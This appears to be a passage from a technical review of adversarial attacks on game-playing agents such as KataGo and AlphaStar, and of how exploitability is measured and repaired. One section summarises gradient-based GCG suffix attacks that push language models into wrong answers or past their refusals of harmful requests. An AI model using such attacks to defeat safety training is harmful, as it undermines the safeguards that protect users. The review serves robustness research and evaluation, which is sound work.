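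Most of these differences don't matter to a person. The defender can capture the small group inside the loop before the loop runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues say that someone who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo seems to have learned separate answers to what a beginner would recognise as the same problem.

KataGo's training project starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions of all kinds, but only a few tenths of a percent from loops. A larger share of loops might help, but it may not be enough. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its games against loop adversaries, and the next adversary still found a loop that worked.

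Hand-made positions can work when the problem is narrower. KataGo's developers used them to fix its play in the flying dagger opening, the one that the transformer lost with after training without them. An opening in one corner starts from the same few moves every time, so a set of examples can cover much more of it. (A single loss is only an illustration, of course.)

### Building attackers into training

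Developers can also train attackers alongside the agent from the start, before its behavior becomes hard to change. DeepMind did this for the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's training league, all of which started as copies of a network trained on human games.

- A main agent plays itself and everyone else in the league. DeepMind trained one for each race and entered these in the final tests.
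- A main exploiter plays against the main agents and looks for their weaknesses. It doesn't have to do well against anyone else.
- A league exploiter plays against every agent in the league, past and present, and looks for weaknesses that they share. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) contrasts this with the main exploiter's much narrower target.

Saved copies of all three stay in the league, so a main agent can keep practising against an exploit after the exploiter has stopped using it. DeepMind also periodically reset the exploiters to the network trained on human games. A reset exploiter has to search for a weakness again and may find a different one. In the nine-round Go experiment, each adversary instead continued from the previous one, which may be why several of them got stuck.

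The league needs to choose opponents carefully because it soon contains hundreds of agents, most of which the main agent already beats. DeepMind's method, prioritised fictitious self-play, favours the ones that still cause trouble. If the main agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $w_B$, the usual form of the rule picks $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{(1-w_B)^2}{\sum_C(1-w_C)^2}.$$

Suppose the league holds three opponents, and the main agent beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the main agent plays the first in about 1% of these games, the second in 28% and the third in 71%. An exploiter that has just found a winning trick immediately becomes a frequent opponent. It comes up less often as the main agent learns to stop the trick, and more often again if the main agent starts to forget how. Main agents also play some of their games against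 their current selves.

DeepMind tested whether exploiters help in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss players. A league of only main agents produced weaker main agents than a league with exploiters, and the league as a whole was easier to exploit. This supports building attackers into training, but DeepMind measured exploitability by playing leagues against each other. Unlike the Go researchers, it did not freeze the finished agent and let outsiders train against it.

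*TStarBot-X* (2020) reports a StarCraft II league that used most of its computing to train exploiters. Of its 96 graphics processors, 64 trained the eight exploiters and 32 trained the one main agent. After 57 days the league had played 25.7 million games and saved 452 versions of the exploiters but only 124 of the main agent. The exploiters' ratings could still catch up with the main agent's as training went on, so the extra computing was at least producing capable opponents.

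An exploiter trained only to win tends to use the first weakness it finds, which is Wu's complaint about the Go adversaries. Researchers at Tencent tried to avoid this in ROA-Star, a StarCraft II agent they presented in 2023, by giving its exploiters goals. For example, an exploiter might have to learn to beat its target using a particular style of play. Exploiters with different goals should find weaknesses that a free search would miss. ROA-Star's agents also learn to infer the opponent's plan during a game.

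The Tencent researchers reported that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. They also tested the finished agent against professional players and called it superhuman, though they had used far less computing power than DeepMind. Like AlphaStar's ladder games, these matches are good evidence of the agent's strength but weaker evidence of its worst-case performance.

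*Learning to Contest* (2026) makes a more direct comparison in a simpler game, where agents share a resource and a selfish agent may try to take more than its share. The researchers trained one set of agents against a fixed attacker that always claimed the resource, and another against a growing pool of trained exploiters. They then measured how much a best-responding attacker could gain against each set. This attacker would score 6 against agents with no protection, but it scored between 1.90 and 2.24 against the first set and between 1.20 and 1.51 against the second. Training against the fixed attacker had not taught the agents when to resist. Training against the pool worked better, but a best response could still exploit those agents.

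### Telling a patch from a general repair

Some repairs stop a kind of failure completely. The passing rule that Wang and colleagues added made the pass attack impossible, however long an adversary trained, though it also created a new weakness. Stardust's patch for the undefended hatchery was narrower, and the bot kept losing to other builds.

A trained repair comes with no such guarantee, so it has to be tested with attacks. These are most informative when they show what a new adversary does after failing with loops. If several adversaries with different starting points all failed with loops and had to find an unrelated attack, the repair would probably cover loops in general. The gift attack alone isn't enough evidence of this, because the same network also lost to a loop. The nine-round repair clearly fails this test, because the atari adversary learned to capture loops even though Tseng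 and colleagues started it from a copy that had not yet learned to do so.

Developers could also hold back some variants, training KataGo on loops with a large eye and testing it on loops with none, or training on small loops and testing on big ones. If it handled the untrained kinds equally well, it would have learned something about loops rather than a list of shapes. Pelrine's pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one without, offer a similar check, because a properly repaired network should evaluate both about the same.

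The "stalling" adversary shows how a patch can look more effective than it is. One of KataGo's default settings stops it from passing early, and the attack depends on this setting when the adversary plays Black. Changing the setting defeats the attack in those games. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the change would have protected KataGo for long, because an adversary trained with the new setting would probably have found another loop attack.

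A repair should also keep the agent's general strength, which developers can check by playing the repaired version against the original. Otherwise, the repaired agent might avoid loops by playing too cautiously everywhere, like the weak early checkpoint that survived the cyclic attack.

League training might produce a Go agent that passes these tests, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods. They also suggest looking for ways to train adversaries with less computing, since attacks used nearly 95% of the total in their nine rounds. The same amount of computing would then allow many more rounds and a wider range of loops. Another option is to keep updating the agent during an attack, so that the adversary no longer has a frozen target.

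## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

New attacks show whether a repaired agent can still be beaten, but developers need a number to compare two agents, or one agent before and after a repair. The natural choice is exploitability, the amount by which a best response to the agent beats the game value. Outside small games, researchers have to rely instead on the score of the best attacker they can build.

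### Exact best responses in small games

The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the challenger's last decisions, the computer picks the option with the highest expected result, given how the target plays. It uses those results to value the decisions one step earlier, and continues until it reaches the start.

Hidden information complicates this, because the challenger can't act differently in two situations that look the same to it. Researchers call a group of such situations an information state. The computer has to choose one action for the whole group, weighting each situation by how likely the target's play was to lead to it.

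For example, suppose two players each put one chip in the pot. The challenger holds a queen, and the target is equally likely to hold a king or a jack. The target may bet one more chip, and the challenger then calls or folds. If the target doesn't bet, they compare cards. This target always bets with a king and bluffs with half its jacks, so it has a king two-thirds of the times it bets. Folding to a bet loses the challenger one chip. Calling loses two chips two-thirds of the time and wins two chips otherwise, for an average loss of 2/3 of a chip, so the best response is to call every time.

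The target bets in three-quarters of hands, costing the challenger an average of 2/3 of a chip each time, and the challenger wins one chip in the rest. The challenger therefore averages −3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 = −1/4 of a chip per hand. The target could have held the challenger to the game value of −1/3 by bluffing with only one jack in three, so its exploitability in this seat is the difference, 1/12 of a chip per hand. A program that mistakenly let the challenger call against jacks and fold against kings would report an average of +1/4, which no player could achieve without seeing the target's card.

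If the target is a neural network, the tester first has to write out its strategy. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes visiting every information state in the game, recording the network's action probabilities at each one, and then running the backwards calculation over the whole game tree. The result is exact for the strategy the network plays, with no sampling error.

Papers usually combine the results for the two seats. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, take the average. If a best response wins an average of $B_1$ from the target when it plays in the first seat and $B_2$ when it plays in the second, then

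$$\mathrm{expl}=\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}.$$

If the game value is $v$ for the first seat, it is $-v$ for the second, so the best response gains $B_1-v$ in the first seat and $B_2+v$ in the second. Adding these gains cancels $v$, so we can compute the sum without knowing the game value. Some papers report this sum, called NashConv, without halving it, which makes the same agent look twice as exploitable.

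An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can expect to do better than break even when the players alternate seats. Other values are hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the exploitability of a player who acts at random. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on 100,000 games of Leduc hold'em with a standard learning algorithm. The best response to this agent would win 2.39 chips per hand, slightly more than the 2.37 that the best response to a random player would win. A strategy very close to equilibrium won only 0.72 chips per hand from the same agent, about 30% of what the best response would win, so testing an agent against a nearly perfect opponent can miss most of its weakness.

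For a long time, researchers published exact exploitability figures mainly for tiny games like Leduc. Rudolph and colleagues argued that these figures can mislead. An agent in a tiny game meets the same few situations repeatedly, and a good score depends on getting the probabilities there almost exactly right, whereas an agent in a large game has to cope with situations it has never seen. They therefore released code for calculating exploitability in five games with millions of information states each, including a form of noughts and crosses in which the players can't see each other's marks. The calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

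Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. The four algorithms built on methods for finding equilibria did not produce less exploitable agents than the three simpler, general-purpose ones. They suspect that earlier work underrated the simpler algorithms partly because researchers had tuned them using head-to-head results, which are hard to interpret when strategies beat each other in cycles.

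### Exact scores for programs designed by a language model

An exact score can also help locate the part of a program that makes it exploitable. In Google DeepMind's 2026 project to have a language model write game-playing algorithms, Li and colleagues calculated exploitability in Leduc, Liar's dice and an even smaller poker game, Kuhn poker. The design process kept programs that won more against the current opponents and never used exploitability as a goal, so the score could reveal problems that didn't show up in those games.

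In Leduc, the search rules the model designed were less exploitable with 100 simulated games per move than a standard search rule was with 1,000, and in Kuhn poker 50 were enough. Combining them with the model's code for suggesting moves and evaluating positions lowered exploitability to 0.907 in Leduc and 0.475 in Liar's dice.

The researchers then added the model's code for guessing the opponent's hidden cards or dice, and exploitability rose by 33% to 1.207 in Leduc and by 20% to 0.570 in Liar's dice. They explain that this code infers what the opponent holds from the opponent's actions, so a worst-case opponent can act deceptively to cause wrong guesses. Such guesses may well help against ordinary opponents, much as a best response to a model of the opponent does. Even without this code, the Leduc agent lost more than a third as much to a best response as a random player would.

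### Local best response in large poker games

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. Developers used to judge their programs by tournament results. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a quick attack called local best response, which looks only one action ahead:

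1. Start by treating every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the target's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the target would have taken that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. On the attacker's turn, estimate the value of each possible action, assuming that the target may fold immediately afterwards but that otherwise nobody bets again.
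4. Choose the action with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

Suppose the pot is $P$, the attacker has nothing to call and it considers betting $a$. The target will fold with probability $f$, and the attacker will win with probability $w$ if the target stays in. The estimated value of the bet is

$$fP+(1-f)\bigl[w(P+a)-(1-w)a\bigr].$$

If the pot holds ten chips and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth four chips. If a ten-chip bet makes the target fold half the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the hands where the target calls, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips. The attacker should bet even though it will usually lose when called.

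The attacker plays these hands by the rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response could win. But the method needs unusual access to the target, because the attacker must be able to look up how the target would act with every hand it might hold.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match between the top three programs ended with a margin of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling ran their attack on two of these programs and several older ones, and it won several big blinds per hand, on the order of a hundred times those margins. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so every program they tested was far more exploitable than one that always folds.

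These programs' developers had simplified the game by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes, then computed an approximate equilibrium for the simpler version. Lisý and Bowling traced considerably more of the weakness to the grouping of hands than to the missing bet sizes. Most rival programs in the competition had simplified the game in the same way, which may be why the weakness didn't show up in the tournament.

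The amount the attack wins can depend heavily on when it is allowed to bet. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a player who always calls, whose true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. The attacker won nothing when it could only fold or call, because it never bet. When it could bet in every round, it won 34 big blinds per hand, since it tended to put in all its chips as soon as it was the favourite instead of waiting for more cards. When it could not bet until the third round, it won 49. Barring early bets therefore improved its score, and someone who had run only one version could have badly underestimated the player's exploitability.

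### Training an exploiter in larger games

Local best response depends on a poker-specific rule of thumb. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network and a tree search, and trained them to exploit one frozen target. They gave the search access to the target's strategy to predict the target's actions and work out which cards it might hold.

They first tested the method on targets whose exploitability they already knew. In Leduc and Liar's dice, the neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of the exact value. They also compared it with local best response in a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, against three simple strategies:

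| Target | Exact value (big blinds, both seats added) | Share found by the trained exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. Local best response does well against a player who always calls because it assumes that nearly every opponent does, but beating a random player takes planning more than one action ahead. Running both methods and keeping the higher score would have given a result within about 1% of the true value for all three targets.

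In Leduc, calculating an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second, while training an exploiter took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Training an exploiter therefore makes sense only when the exact calculation is impossible or uninformative.

In chess and Go, an exact measure of exploitability would often be uninformative. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who finds one winning game can repeat it. A strong chess program with a single losing line is therefore as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggested measuring instead how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training the attacker needs.

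They attacked a chess program that they had trained themselves, using copies saved at different stages. The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against copies saved after 100,000 or more. Those later copies might seem robust, but the finished program could not beat the higher levels of Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine. The researchers think the exploiter failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. They suggested starting it from a network that already knew how to play. (The researchers who attacked KataGo avoided this problem by starting with easier opponents.)

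The researchers' exploiter beat a Go program they had trained, no matter how much the program searched. It used a weakness in how the program handled the end of the game, similar to the pass attack on KataGo. More search made the exploiter take much longer to find this weakness, a difference that its final win rate alone would not show.

### Exploiting a Liar's Poker agent

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a hidden set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly through self-play to play small versions of the game. In the two-player version with three digits each, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against former Wall Street traders who had played for high stakes.

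The researchers then froze Solly and trained a separate exploiter against it for each position at the table, for a million steps each. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against the exploiters and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Against the traders it had lost 4 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10. The exploiters may have done better than the traders, but the sample of human games is too small to tell.

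In the three-player game, an exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round against a version from very early in training and about 0.25 against later versions, so Solly became harder for this exploiter to beat. But three-player games have no game value that a player can guarantee alone, so the 0.25 shows only what this exploiter won from two copies of Solly.

Dewey and colleagues call their scores lower bounds on exploitability. They also tried an exploiter with layers four times as large, and it did no better, so network size probably wasn't what limited the scores. A better learning algorithm or longer training might still raise them, because the larger exploiter used the same kind of algorithm.

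### Exploiting fighting-game agents

Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports attacks on agents that play Street Fighter II. The experiments date from 2024, when Li, Ding and colleagues introduced the testing platform in *FightLadder*. The researchers trained agents with five two-player methods and selected each method's highest-rated agent for each side of the screen. They froze each agent and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving, using three random seeds. They also attacked an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

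| How the agent trained | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League with exploiters, as for AlphaStar | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Against a calculated mixture of past opponents | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Against the opponent's current version | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Same, but one side learns more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Against past opponents chosen at random | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
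| Against the built-in opponent only | Not listed | 99% / 99% |

The exploiters beat all of these agents. On the left side, the league agent was rated about 600 points above the slow-learning pair, which predicts that it would win 97% of games between them, yet the exploiters beat the two almost equally often. On the right side, the lowest-rated agent was slightly harder to exploit than the league agent. Win rates varied by up to five percentage points across seeds, so the small differences between methods may be noise.

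Ding concludes that two-player training made agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent did. Most of the figures support this, but the improvement is small, and one of the two-player methods did no better on the left side. Scores this close to 100% also make the agents hard to tell apart. Measuring how much training an exploiter needed to reach, say, a 75% win rate might have distinguished them better.

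People also found weaknesses. Ding reports that simple tactics, such as blocking and using low kicks at the right moment, beat the agents "rather consistently", but doesn't give the number of games. A low kick is much easier for a person to copy than the behaviour of a neural network trained for millions of steps.

### Close matches and a 28-point gap

In a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, two agents were close when they played each other, but an exploiter did much better against one than the other. One was ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition and chooses its moves directly from a neural network without searching. Rubin (2026) built the other in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*. It samples possible hands and decks for its opponent, tries out its own turn in each sampled case and picks the plan with the best average result.

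Rubin first repeated a published attack on ByteRL. The original attacker's win rate had settled at 90.4%, and his settled at 90.1%, which is good evidence that he reproduced the attack correctly. He then trained the same kind of attacker against his own agent with two search settings.

| Target | Attacker's settled win rate | Attacker's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search over 16 sampled cases | 61.9% | 65.0% |
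| Search over 64 sampled cases | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The attacker's win rate against the 16-case version was 28 percentage points lower than against ByteRL. In direct play against ByteRL, Rubin's agent won 50.5% of games when it treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, and 56.6% when it based its guesses on the cards another competitor's program had chosen. Both results come from searches over 64 cases, so neither measures how well the 16-case version plays against ByteRL.

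The attacker did better against the 64-case version than against the 16-case one, which is surprising if search provides the protection. But Rubin trained only one attacker per target, so luck in training could explain the 7-point difference between the two search settings. Luck is less likely to explain the 28-point gap, since both search versions did much better than ByteRL.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to ByteRL. Rubin's agent knew which cards were in its opponent's deck during the attacks, but not in those direct games. With this information, it won about 60% of its games against ByteRL, so the agents in the attack tests were less evenly matched than the direct results suggest. The attacker also used no search of its own, and a searching agent may be harder for such an attacker to learn from, as the chess program was for Timbers and colleagues.

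In Rubin's strictest test of direct play, a different version had to meet the competition's time limit without knowing the deck. It won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL. He didn't measure how exploitable this version was.

### A test protocol

These studies suggest how to run an attack so that other people can interpret the score:

1. Freeze the target and record its version, its settings and the rules of the game. State its search budget as a number of positions or simulations, because a time limit gives a stronger target on a faster computer.
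2. State what the attacker can see and how much computing it uses. Local best response reads the target's probabilities for every possible hand, while the Street Fighter exploiters only played games. An attacker with more access should find more, so scores obtained with different access aren't directly comparable.
3. Try each attack on a target with a known weakness. If it fails there, its failure against the real target means little.
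4. Use several attack methods, and train each one from several random seeds.
5. Plot the attacker's score against the computing used. If the score is still rising at the end, say so. If it is flat, this attacker has stopped improving, but another might not.
6. Choose the best attacker and test it in new games, with a number of games set in advance.
7. Report the score with an interval, and next to it the score of a normal opponent of similar strength.

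The best attacker across all training seeds gives the strongest lower bound on an agent's exploitability, because a weakness is real even if only one seed in ten finds it. The spread of results across seeds shows how easily someone else using the same method could find the weakness.

The new games in step 6 matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a tester saves 50 copies of an attacker during training, each with a true win rate of 60%, and plays 100 games with each. The highest score will be about 71% on average, purely by luck. ByteRL's attacker shows a similar difference: its win rate peaked at 97.0% but settled at 90.1%.

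Setting the number of games in advance prevents a related error. Suppose two equally good agents play up to 1,000 games, and a tester checks for a statistically significant difference after every 100, stopping as soon as one appears. The tester will wrongly report a difference about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Rubin avoided this by fixing the agent's settings, the number of games and the random seeds before his 10,000-game test.

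For an attacker that wins 620 of 1,000 new games, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.62\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{1000}}\approx0.62\pm0.03,$$

or 59% to 65%. If the game is symmetric and has no draws, its value is 50%, so the attacker's score puts the target's exploitability at 12 points or more. Allowing for luck in the games, the tester can be confident of at least about 9. The upper end of the interval is not a limit on exploitability, because a different attacker might win 90%.

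This formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For an attacker that wins all 50 of its games, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which Rubin used, gives 93% to 100%. Both formulas assume that the games are independent. If the target and the attacker each always play the same move in the same position, they may play the same game 1,000 times, and the tester learns no more than from one game. Varying the starting positions, maps or decks solves this.

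Comparing two targets takes more games than measuring one. If attackers win 62% of 1,000 games against the old version of an agent and 58% of 1,000 against the repaired one, the measured improvement is 4 points with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the repair may not have helped. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 games against each version. The margin accounts only for chance variation in those games. The win rate may also have dropped because the attacker for the repaired version had a worse training run, and testing that requires training more attackers against both versions.

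## Judging what an exploit shows

People can disagree about what even a carefully measured win rate means. The disputes over KataGo began almost as soon as an amateur beat it.

### Is a program superhuman if an amateur can beat it?

Kellin Pelrine's wins prompted a February 2023 online post called *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It described Pelrine as an unusually skilled amateur but "definitely not a professional", and argued that people should stop saying that machines had decisively overtaken humans at Go.

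A reader objected that Pelrine was carrying out a plan that a computer had found after a lot of training. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation, and that someone who used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite chess openings, and then won with it, would have beaten Carlsen. The reader answered that the real winner would be in doubt if the preparation involved millions of queries to a "Magnus simulator".

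People disagree about what an exploit shows partly because "superhuman" can refer to a program's average results or to its results against a prepared opponent. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo overtook ELF after 513 V100 days of training, about 3% of its eventual total, so an expert who doesn't know the loop trick has very little chance against it. But an amateur who has prepared the trick wins almost every time, and KataGo's average results would barely change if few opponents used it.

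So KataGo is "superhuman" in the sense that it beats the best players in an ordinary match, but not in the sense that no person can beat it. Tseng and colleagues proposed a stricter term, "human-robust", for a program that is superhuman consistently and not just most of the time. In their test, an imagined observer who knows everything about the game picks moments for a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, to take over from the program. If the person consistently and intentionally gets a much better result than the program would have, the program is not human-robust against the set of opponents tested.

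The word "intentionally" excludes habits that work only by luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but happens to stop a loop attack, and they lose the protection once they learn not to do it. KataGo fails even the weakest version of the test. Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can find the right defence to all their attacks virtually 100% of the time.

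The definition favors the person, because being handed the game at the critical moment is a hint that something is wrong. The hint probably matters little here, since novices have beaten the loop adversary when playing from the first move, without being told when to worry.

### Frozen copies and unlimited attempts

A better complaint about the test is that the adversary played about a million games against a program that could not change. People lose to prepared opponents too, but a professional who lost to a loop two or three times would work out why. If a plan wins 90% of games until the opponent understands it, a person who needs three losses to understand it would lose about three games to it, however long the match, while a program that can't change would lose about 900 games out of 1,000.

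This objection is fair if the result is taken as a comparison of skill, because the result combines a mistake with an inability to correct it. But many deployed systems can't correct their mistakes either. Wang and colleagues chose a frozen target because developers commonly release a trained model and don't update its parameters, and anyone who can run a copy can attack it in the same way.

An operator could keep the program private and limit how often each user plays. At 100 games a day, a million games would take 27 years, so it would be hard to train an adversary directly against the program. But an attacker could still use a plan that works on a similar program. Pelrine beat the KGS bot without access to its network or many practice games against it. David Wu reported in the comments on the online post that he had tried loop positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all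 three badly misjudged them. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a plan on an open program and use it against a closed one.

Some exploits of fixed programs only replay a game that the program has already lost. A developer can stop this by making the program vary its moves, but that would do much less against a plan that a player can start from many different positions. A member of Wang's team wrote under the same post that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first exploit to beat top programs consistently without repeating a specific sequence, even when the programs used substantial search.

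Whether it is fair to attack a frozen version of a program depends on how people will use the program. A million games against one version exaggerate the risk if the program's author watches the results and uploads a fix within weeks, as happened with Stardust, but not if the program runs unchanged for a year against strangers.

### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find

The flaw hardly matters to someone reviewing ordinary games. Wu estimated that large loops of the dangerous kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo or used it to analyse their games since its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

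But Wu's figure describes players who aren't trying to make loops. The frequency changes as soon as someone has a reason to look. If an attack costs $C$ to develop, works with probability $w$ and earns $G$ each time it works, it pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{C}{wG}$$

attempts, ignoring any cost of the attempts themselves. The loop adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or about 53,000 hours. Suppose an hour costs one dollar. An attack that works 70% of the time and earns $1,000 per success would break even after about 76 attempts. Nobody earns that much from casual online Go, which may be why nobody had looked very hard. An attacker might earn it from an automated trading program.

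Once someone has published the plan, $C$ is close to zero for everyone else. A member of Wang's team pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have used the plan successfully by hand against several versions of KataGo, even after giving the program nine extra stones.

### Do stronger programs have fewer such failures?

The online post's author had been "utterly certain" that Go programs had learned basic concepts such as living and dead groups. After the attack, the author thought KataGo might have one or two faults that extra training could remove, or that a new adversary might always find another fault. The later attacks on repaired versions favour the second possibility, at least for loops.

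More search helps against some attacks more than others. Tseng and colleagues suggested comparing the benefit with a baseline, which they measured by having a program play a copy of itself with a fixed search budget and recording how quickly its win rate rose as it searched more. If the win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary, the extra search is doing little to correct the program's mistakes. This happened with all their repaired programs against the strongest adversaries, although extra search worked fairly well against the gift and atari attacks.

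Researchers can vary size more systematically with language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Two of the Go researchers, Tseng and Gleave, took part. In most of the tests, a model had to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and the attacker added a short string to make it answer wrongly. The researchers counted only cases that the model had got right before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary errors wouldn't look like successful attacks. The results below are for the GCG attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose the added text.

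| Task | Models | What happened as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | Pythia, 7.6 million to 12 billion | Attack success fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is an email spam? | Pythia, 124 million to 6.7 billion | Attack success rose |
| Which of two words is longer? | Pythia | No clear benefit |
| Refuse a harmful request | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5 to 14 billion | Attack success fell steadily |

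Size alone therefore did not reliably protect the models. Howe and colleagues think the results differed on the last task because those models had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

They also trained models against the attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to improve. At every size tested, the attacker did better when both sides doubled their computing. This advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually disappear, but that is an extrapolation well beyond 14 billion parameters. GCG also needs access to the model's parameters, which the Go attackers didn't use.

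### Language models in competitive games

A language model can lose to a fixed program simply because the program plays better. Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats the target but loses to an opponent the target beats. Few published tests of language models in games check for this pattern.

Some of the reported losses look like the result of generally weak play. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) cites earlier language-model agents for StarCraft II that won as few as 8% of games against the game's built-in scripted opponent at level 6, and none at level 7. In poker, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compared eight language models, up to OpenAI's o4-mini, with programs trained by standard methods, and most of the models did worse. Some of the larger models matched or beat programs that don't aim for equilibrium play. The paper takes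 this as a sign that the models can exploit such opponents, but they may just have been better players.

Rules can make up for some of this weakness. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave a language model advice written by human poker experts. The advice was selected to fit the current hand and limited the model to reasonable actions. They report that neither the rules nor the model played well alone, but the combination competed with systems built on millions of core-hours of computing. Even if it is that strong, a best response might still win a lot from it.

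The Liar's Poker study comes closer to showing a repeatable weakness. Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3, with a margin of error of about three points. Solly learned through self-play, not by studying o3, so this result too could reflect ordinary strength. But Dewey and colleagues read o3's reasoning and found that the model wasn't adapting to its opponents or using the history of play to look for their habits. Its strategy therefore stays effectively the same from one hand to the next, so an exploiter trained against o3 might win considerably more than Solly did.

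Language models can also write the program that plays, and revise it after seeing the results. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran 1,680 such tournaments among eight models, in six games. They also tested models against fixed programs written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, their top-ranked model, won no rounds against one expert's bot. In another test, models tried to climb rankings of 58 human programs for one game and 264 for another. To move past each program, a model had to win most of seven rounds, including the last. No model reached the top of either ranking.

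These programs were good in general and their authors hadn't written them to beat language models, so the losses don't show an opponent-specific weakness. The losses do suggest that the models were poor at finding a counter to an opponent that never changed. Yang and colleagues found that most models revised their code without good evidence from the game logs, and that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of the rounds.

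Seeing the opponent's code didn't help much either. In the game Core War, three models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it opened the code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues also saw, less convincingly, a failure to adapt in Claude Sonnet 4.5's results against other models. It won 71% of all rounds but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Losses are more common against strong opponents, so the round after a loss is likely to be harder than average. If a program that never changes won 95% of rounds against seven in ten of its opponents and 15% against the rest, it would win 71% overall but only 25% after a loss.

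Lucas (2026) wrote in June, in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026*, that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had so far produced the best entries in a contest where programs play the strategy game Planet Wars against each other. A program designed with the help of a language model had come third in an earlier round.

Newer tests are better at finding specific weaknesses. The MicroRTS LLM Competition (2026) sets language models against six reference programs, three of them rushes, in a simplified real-time strategy game. The organisers list results for each opponent separately, so a model that does well overall but always loses to one rush would stand out.

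*RevengeBench* (2026) uses the language model as the attacker against a fixed program. The model revises its counter-strategy over five rounds of 30 games. It is given either no information about the target's code, a reconstruction of the code based on the target's behaviour, or the real code. Comparing the three conditions should show how much knowing the opponent helps. However, the instructions discourage exploits that would fail if the target changed slightly, so a small difference between conditions wouldn't rule out the existence of a narrow exploit.

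An agent can have a high total score and still fail to beat a particular fixed opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents against bots from past tournaments. A language-model agent scored 155.2 in total, and the best self-play agent scored 148.5. An agent trained against the bots themselves scored 247.0 but couldn't beat the top two, which people had written by hand more than 20 years earlier.

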